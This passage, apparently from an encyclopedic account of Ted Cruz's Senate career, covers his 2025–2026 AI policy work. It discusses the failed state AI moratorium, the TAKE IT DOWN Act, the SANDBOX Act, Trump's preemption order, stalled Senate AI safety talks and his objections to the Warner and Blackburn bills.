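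On April 7, 2025, Cruz wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit that had convened more than 200 state lawmakers to work on AI bills. He asked whether federal grants had influenced this work (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). In February 2024, the Forum had announced two research grants under a headline about advancing Biden's executive order. After Trump revoked the order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, the Forum changed the headline to one about privacy technology. Cruz gave it two weeks to produce a list of its lobbyists, its AI meetings since the start of 2024 and its communications about the AI Safety Institute.

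An archived copy of the announcement supports his account of the headline. He wrote only "One wonders" on the more serious question of whether the grants had influenced the state work, and the Forum had already stopped supporting the lawmakers' group in February. A stronger argument appears in a footnote. The Biden administration had made a voluntary AI risk framework binding on federal agencies through its purchasing rules, and bills in Virginia, Texas and Colorado had drawn on the same guidance. He had worried in 2024 that voluntary guidance would become mandatory in this way.

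Cruz especially disliked the Texas bill. His office said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* that the original version would have required testing before anyone could use an AI system and exposed developers to broad liability for discrimination. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill, so Cruz was already in a dispute with his own party at home.

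### The May 2025 hearing

On May 8, Cruz chaired a hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. He said Congress should treat AI as it had treated the early internet. He argued that in the 1990s Washington chose light regulation and passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws would not "balkanize" online trade. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one was now more than 50% larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale energy.

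The comparison has some problems. The 1998 moratorium covered only taxes, and it originally lasted three years, not ten. The 1990s show that an industry can grow quickly under light federal regulation, but not that it needs states to stop regulating it. Exchange rates and faster US population growth also explain part of the gap with Europe.

Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful a European-style approval process would be. Altman said it would be "disastrous", and Smith said states should avoid such requirements too. But when Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. The California legislature had passed S.B. 1047, a safety bill for frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it, but Cruz said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated".

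Cruz told the hearing that he would soon introduce a bill to remove barriers to AI and "prevent needless state overregulation", but the House acted on state laws first.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz wrote one significant new rule for technology companies, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he introduced in 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He often cited it as his example of a targeted law. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, and the House passed it 409–2 in April (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Trump signed it on May 19.

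The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

The act also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to accept reports from victims, remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The criminal ban took effect at once, while platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. The Justice Department prosecutes the crimes, and the FTC can seek civil penalties from platforms that don't comply.

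Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected mainly to the removal rule. Two days leaves platforms little time to check whether a request is genuine. Copyright law lets people contest a takedown and penalizes knowingly false requests, but this act has neither safeguard. It also protects platforms from lawsuits when they remove lawful images in good faith, so their safest choice is often to delete whatever someone reports. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of the two House Republicans who voted no, called the bill ripe for abuse.

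Supporters answered that delay does serious harm to victims. At the May hearing, Klobuchar attributed more than 20 suicides of young people in one year to the spread or threatened spread of such images. That is a good reason for a fast deadline, but it doesn't explain why the act lacks a way to appeal. Cruz had spent years accusing platforms of removing too much lawful speech, and the act gave them a reason to remove more, although only within a narrow category of images.

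### From a ban to a condition on funding

On May 14, 2025, six days after Cruz's hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws at the end of a 26-hour session, as Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reported. The main clause, quoted in Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The text exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like other technology. The full House passed the moratorium on May 22 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill.

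Republicans had 53 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. So they planned to pass the tax bill through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that don't directly affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have violated it.

Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of new federal funding. Under the text his committee released on June 5, the federal government would add $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, an existing $42 billion broadband program. States that wanted the new money would have to pause their AI laws for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that this version complied with the Byrd Rule.

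Cantwell argued that the change created a loophole that put all $42 billion in broadband funding at risk, so a state might have to choose between its AI laws and its rural broadband. Texas had the largest allocation, about $3.3 billion. Cruz's side replied in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that the $500 million program was optional. A state that joined could still enforce "tech-neutral" laws, which don't single out AI, on matters such as privacy and child safety. Cruz released a revised text on June 25, and the parliamentarian approved the provision again. But the broadband link had already helped opponents rally support, as Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) described.

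The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Club for Growth, which had helped elect Cruz in 2012, supported him. They said small companies could not afford to follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Four Republican senators openly opposed the moratorium: Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a member of Cruz's own committee.

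### The Blackburn deal and the 99–1 vote

Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that she had dropped her plan to strip the provision from the bill.

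The deal lasted about a day. Its exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law written specifically about AI usually burdens AI more than anything else. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably lose its protection, partly because a comma suggested that the burden test applied to the whole list of exempt laws, not just the last item. Cantwell collected this and many other criticisms in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

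Blackburn withdrew on the evening of June 30 and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate adopted it 99–1 after 4 a.m. the next morning, with Cruz voting in favor. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote against the amendment (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

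Cruz told the Senate that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups for its failure. Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium.

The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to the provision. The Texas Tribune had reported that most of the 47 Democrats wanted to remove it. If all of them did, the four Republican opponents brought the total to 51, just enough to remove it. Once Blackburn had switched sides, the remaining supporters had little to gain by voting to keep a provision that was going to be removed anyway.

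### States' rights and the Texas AI law

The moratorium also threatened a new law in Cruz's own state. In June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott, who had earlier hired Cruz as solicitor general, signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, to take effect in January 2026. The law was much milder than the bill Cruz had criticized in April. It bans using AI to create a social credit system, encourage self-harm or commit crimes, and lets companies test new products under relaxed rules.

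Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, urged Cruz and John Cornyn, the state's other U.S. senator, to remove the moratorium. In a letter quoted by The Dallas Express (2025), she invoked the Tenth Amendment and wrote that Congress "would be trampling on states rights". She also feared that the moratorium would undermine Texas's laws against AI-generated child pornography. Cruz's text would have spared general laws on child pornography, but she had reason to worry about laws written specifically for AI.

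The Tenth Amendment argument was fairly weak as constitutional law. Congress can displace state laws that regulate interstate commerce. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting, holding that Congress may regulate private businesses but may not give orders to state legislatures. The House moratorium looked somewhat like such an order, because it restricted states and set no rules for AI companies. Hung argues that it strained the limits of permissible preemption. But the Court also said in *Murphy* that Congress can give businesses a right to operate free of state regulation, as it did for airlines, and the House text could probably have qualified as a law of that kind.

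Cruz's Senate version also raised the question of whether it coerced states. He said it applied only to states that "voluntarily" sought the money. In 2012, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding for refusing to expand the program under Obama's health law. A state can easily turn down a share of $500 million, but the states had a better case if Cantwell was right that the $42 billion was at stake, though Medicaid is a much larger part of their budgets than broadband.

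The critics' policy arguments were stronger. State privacy regulators wrote in a letter posted by the California Attorney General that Congress very rarely preempts state law without passing a federal law on the same subject. Blackburn made a similar point on the Senate floor, saying that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted.

Cruz gave his best-known answer on federalism at a Politico summit on September 16, 2025, eleven weeks after he lost the vote. He said he was a "ferocious believer in federalism and states' rights" but that Congress should set the rules for interstate commerce. MeriTalk reported that he called for "one clear federal standard" and criticized Colorado's AI law, which requires companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI in areas such as hiring and housing.

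Cruz's argument applies well to the companies that build frontier models. They sell the same model throughout the country, so a large state like California can in practice set the rules for everyone. This resembles the state licensing problem he studied at the FTC.

The Commerce Clause argument works less well for the Colorado law. If a landlord in Denver uses software to choose tenants, the software may come from another state, but states have long regulated housing discrimination. Reading the Commerce Clause broadly enough to take that subject away from Colorado comes close to the reading Cruz objected to in his Princeton thesis. Colorado had just delayed its law until June 2026 because of the cost of compliance. The delay supports his view that such laws can be expensive, but it also shows a state correcting its own mistake.

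The moratorium also lacked the federal standard Cruz asked for in September. Some supporters, including the National Retail Federation, said a pause would give Congress time to write one, but the pause would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress did.

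## Chairmanship after the moratorium's defeat, September 2025 to December 2026

On September 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 to remove his moratorium, Cruz released a broader framework for federal AI legislation with five aims. He wanted Congress to clear away rules that slow AI development, protect free speech from government pressure on AI companies, prevent a patchwork of state rules, stop criminals from using AI for scams, and defend human dignity, a heading under which he warned of AI-driven eugenics. The framework was an outline, and only the first aim came with a bill, the SANDBOX Act.

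Cruz promoted the plan at two summits the following week. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that whichever country wins the AI race will build its values into the technology, which under China would be "a tool for global surveillance and control". He also called for the Kids Off Social Media Act, which would bar children under 13 from having accounts and stop platforms from using algorithms to push content to anyone under 17.

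### The SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under relaxed rules while regulators watch. The Texas AI law of June 2025 set one up for the state, and Cruz's bill would create a federal one under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

A company that develops or deploys an AI product would apply to OSTP to waive or modify a federal regulation that impeded it. The company would have to show that the benefits outweighed the risks of harm to health and safety, financial harm to consumers, and unfair or deceptive practices, and explain how it would reduce those risks. OSTP would send the application to the agency that enforces the rule. For an AI tool that reads X-rays, that would probably be the Food and Drug Administration.

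The agency would have 90 days to decide and would be presumed to consent if it did not answer. If it refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. OSTP would report to Congress each year on the waivers and recommend which rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could vote on those recommendations under a fast-track procedure. The waivers would not cover state laws.

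Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the bill would turn Americans into test subjects. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, warned that those companies could trade money or political favors for waivers. Cruz answered that a sandbox is "not a free pass", because companies would still have to obey consumer protection, contract and negligence laws. He also said the bill would let new companies try things that existing rules had not anticipated.

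Cruz's answer addresses the safety objection better than the objection about favors. A political appointee could approve an application that an agency's experts had rejected, and a large company is more likely than a startup to have friends in the White House. Cruz had warned in 2024 that rich AI companies were trying to capture their regulators, and the appeal would give those companies another official to lobby.

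The bill went to Cruz's committee but had not become law a year later. On September 30, 2026, he was still citing the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only major AI bill the current Congress had enacted, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Trump's executive order and *Medellín*

Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill in late 2025 and gave up in early December. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order on the subject instead. David Sacks, his AI adviser, led work on the order, and Cruz attended the signing in the Oval Office.

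The order left state AI laws in force but directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court, on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal law. The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it found most onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Other agencies had to look for grants to which they could attach similar conditions. The order also directed the FCC and the FTC to consider whether their existing powers let them preempt state rules, and asked White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

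In *Medellín v. Texas*, Cruz had persuaded the Supreme Court that a president could not, on his own authority, make state courts set aside state law. Bush's memorandum in that case was aimed at the outcome in state courts, while Trump's order instructed only federal officials. A state law on the Commerce Department's list therefore stays in force unless a court strikes it down, an agency preempts it using power Congress has granted, or the state yields.

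Cruz could therefore support the lawsuits without contradicting what he argued in *Medellín*, because a judge decides them. While he was at the FTC, out-of-state wineries had used the same clause of the Constitution to challenge state shipping bans. The suits may be hard to win, though. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. An AI law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike is in a similar position.

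The comparison with *Medellín* is closer on funding. Cruz's first argument in that case was that Bush was making law that the Senate had declined to make. In July 2025 the Senate refused to make broadband money conditional on state AI laws, but five months later Trump's order imposed such a condition on some of that money. The order applied to the roughly $20 billion left over after states had paid for broadband construction, much more than the $500 million that Cruz said his version put at stake.

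Congress decides what conditions go with federal grants, so the administration needs to find its authority in the broadband law. It has an argument, because that law gives the Commerce Department some discretion over how states spend leftover funds, and the order limited the condition to what federal law allows. But the states' lawyers could draw heavily on what Cruz argued in 2007 about the powers of Congress. His commandeering argument would help them less, because a state can turn the money down.

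### The House draft and the Senate safety talks

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that paired preemption with federal rules, which Cruz's moratorium had not done. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the terms. For three years, states could not enforce laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

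The draft was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium. It would have left in place most of what Cruz disliked in Colorado's law on hiring and housing, because those provisions concern the use of AI. It would have overridden state safety laws for frontier models in California, New York and Illinois. His argument for a national rule is strongest for laws of this kind, but safety groups still objected. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

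Cruz pursued a separate bill in the Senate. He scheduled a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, for the weeks before the August recess. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz then canceled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. That summer he also told Trump in the Oval Office that a wider package had no realistic path through the Senate. The package would have combined preemption, children's online safety and Marsha Blackburn's bill on AI copies of people's voices and faces.

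By September, Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, his partner on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Public alarm had grown. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI stocks fell on September 14 after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

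Aides and lobbyists described the draft to Rozen. It would impose a "duty of care" on developers, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test their products. Another part, still under discussion, would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. That part would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

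Cruz had dismissed the existential dangers of AI in 2024 and opposed European-style approval in 2025, but he was now negotiating over a federal power to stop a release. It isn't clear how much of the draft he favored, since the senators had published no text and it was Klobuchar who was publicly insisting on government testing. He described the effort more narrowly, writing on X that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, according to Stan. He still supported preemption, which had become part of a bargain in which the federal government would regulate the worst risks and the states would stop regulating.

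The talks then stalled. On September 29, Cruz said that without a bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Even with a deal, the bill would have been unlikely to pass, because Trump had said existing law already gave the government enough power over AI companies.

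### The AI Safety Board bill

Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Under this procedure, a bill passes without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Cruz's objection blocked the request, though Warner could still try again or take the bill through committee. Senators use unanimous consent mostly for uncontroversial business, and sometimes to make an opponent object in public.

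According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release so it could look for dangers. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

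Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as he could and that every senator he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Brian Schatz, a cosponsor, argued that voluntary rules would not hold and asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey cited the incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

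Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges", which fits the court review in the draft he was negotiating. He said that federal standards for advanced AI must also address the patchwork of state laws, and that the United States was in an economic and ideological race with China. He added that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

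His complaint about haste had some merit. The bill did not yet have a number, and unanimous consent would have created a new regulator without amendments or a vote. But Cruz chaired the committee that could have given it a hearing, and he had canceled his own markup two months before. His point about judges is more substantial, because a company whose product is held back by an agency would want a quick appeal to someone outside it. He could have proposed such an appeal as an amendment to Warner's bill.

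While the senators argued, Trump had lunch at the White House with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and other executives. They signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps to take. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the steps included internal controls and outside review. The accord was voluntary, although according to its text it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

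Republican Josh Hawley disagreed, calling for mandatory testing of models before release in a Washington Post op-ed the same day. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner said on October 1 he would keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to be away until after the election.

On September 30, Cruz also blocked a request for unanimous consent from a fellow Republican, Blackburn. She was seeking to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give Americans a federal property right in their voice and likeness and let them sue over AI-generated copies. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee that summer. According to Raw Story, he now said it needed more work to protect free speech, since satire from a site like The Onion might violate it. Chris Coons of Delaware, a Democratic cosponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go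 AI-related bill there is".

It was harder to complain of haste here, after hearings and a committee vote. The concern about satire was reasonable, but free-speech groups had raised a similar one about Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN Act, and he had not let it delay that bill.

### The 2026 election and the end of the chairmanship

Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats in the November 3, 2026 election, giving them a majority of at least 54, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Cruz's chairmanship should therefore end in January 2027, after two years. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member, is the most likely successor because, as Jenner & Block explained, seniority usually matters most in choosing a chair. Cruz would probably become ranking member again. Republican rules allow a senator six years in that role on a committee, and he has served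 two.

Without the chair, Cruz would lose control of the agenda but keep some of his power over AI bills. He did not need the chair to stop Warner or Blackburn. Democrats will also be short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto what they pass.

Since the election, Cruz has used the time he has left to move nominees. The main dispute is over Danielle Thumann Severs, an FCC nominee who would give Republicans a 3–1 majority on the commission. Committee Democrats asked Cruz to wait until January and consider her together with Democratic nominees, including Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat. They also reminded him that he had once opposed confirming controversial nominees in a lame duck session (Radcliffe, 2026, *Democrats Invoke Ted Cruz's own words in bid to block FCC nominee*). Cruz refused to move the November 18 vote, and his spokesperson suggested that the Democrats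 take up the missing Democratic nominations with the White House.

The debate on AI has moved away from Cruz's position on state laws. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills on frontier models, including a revised version of Trahan's. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as the draft Cruz discussed in September might have done. None would preempt stronger state laws.
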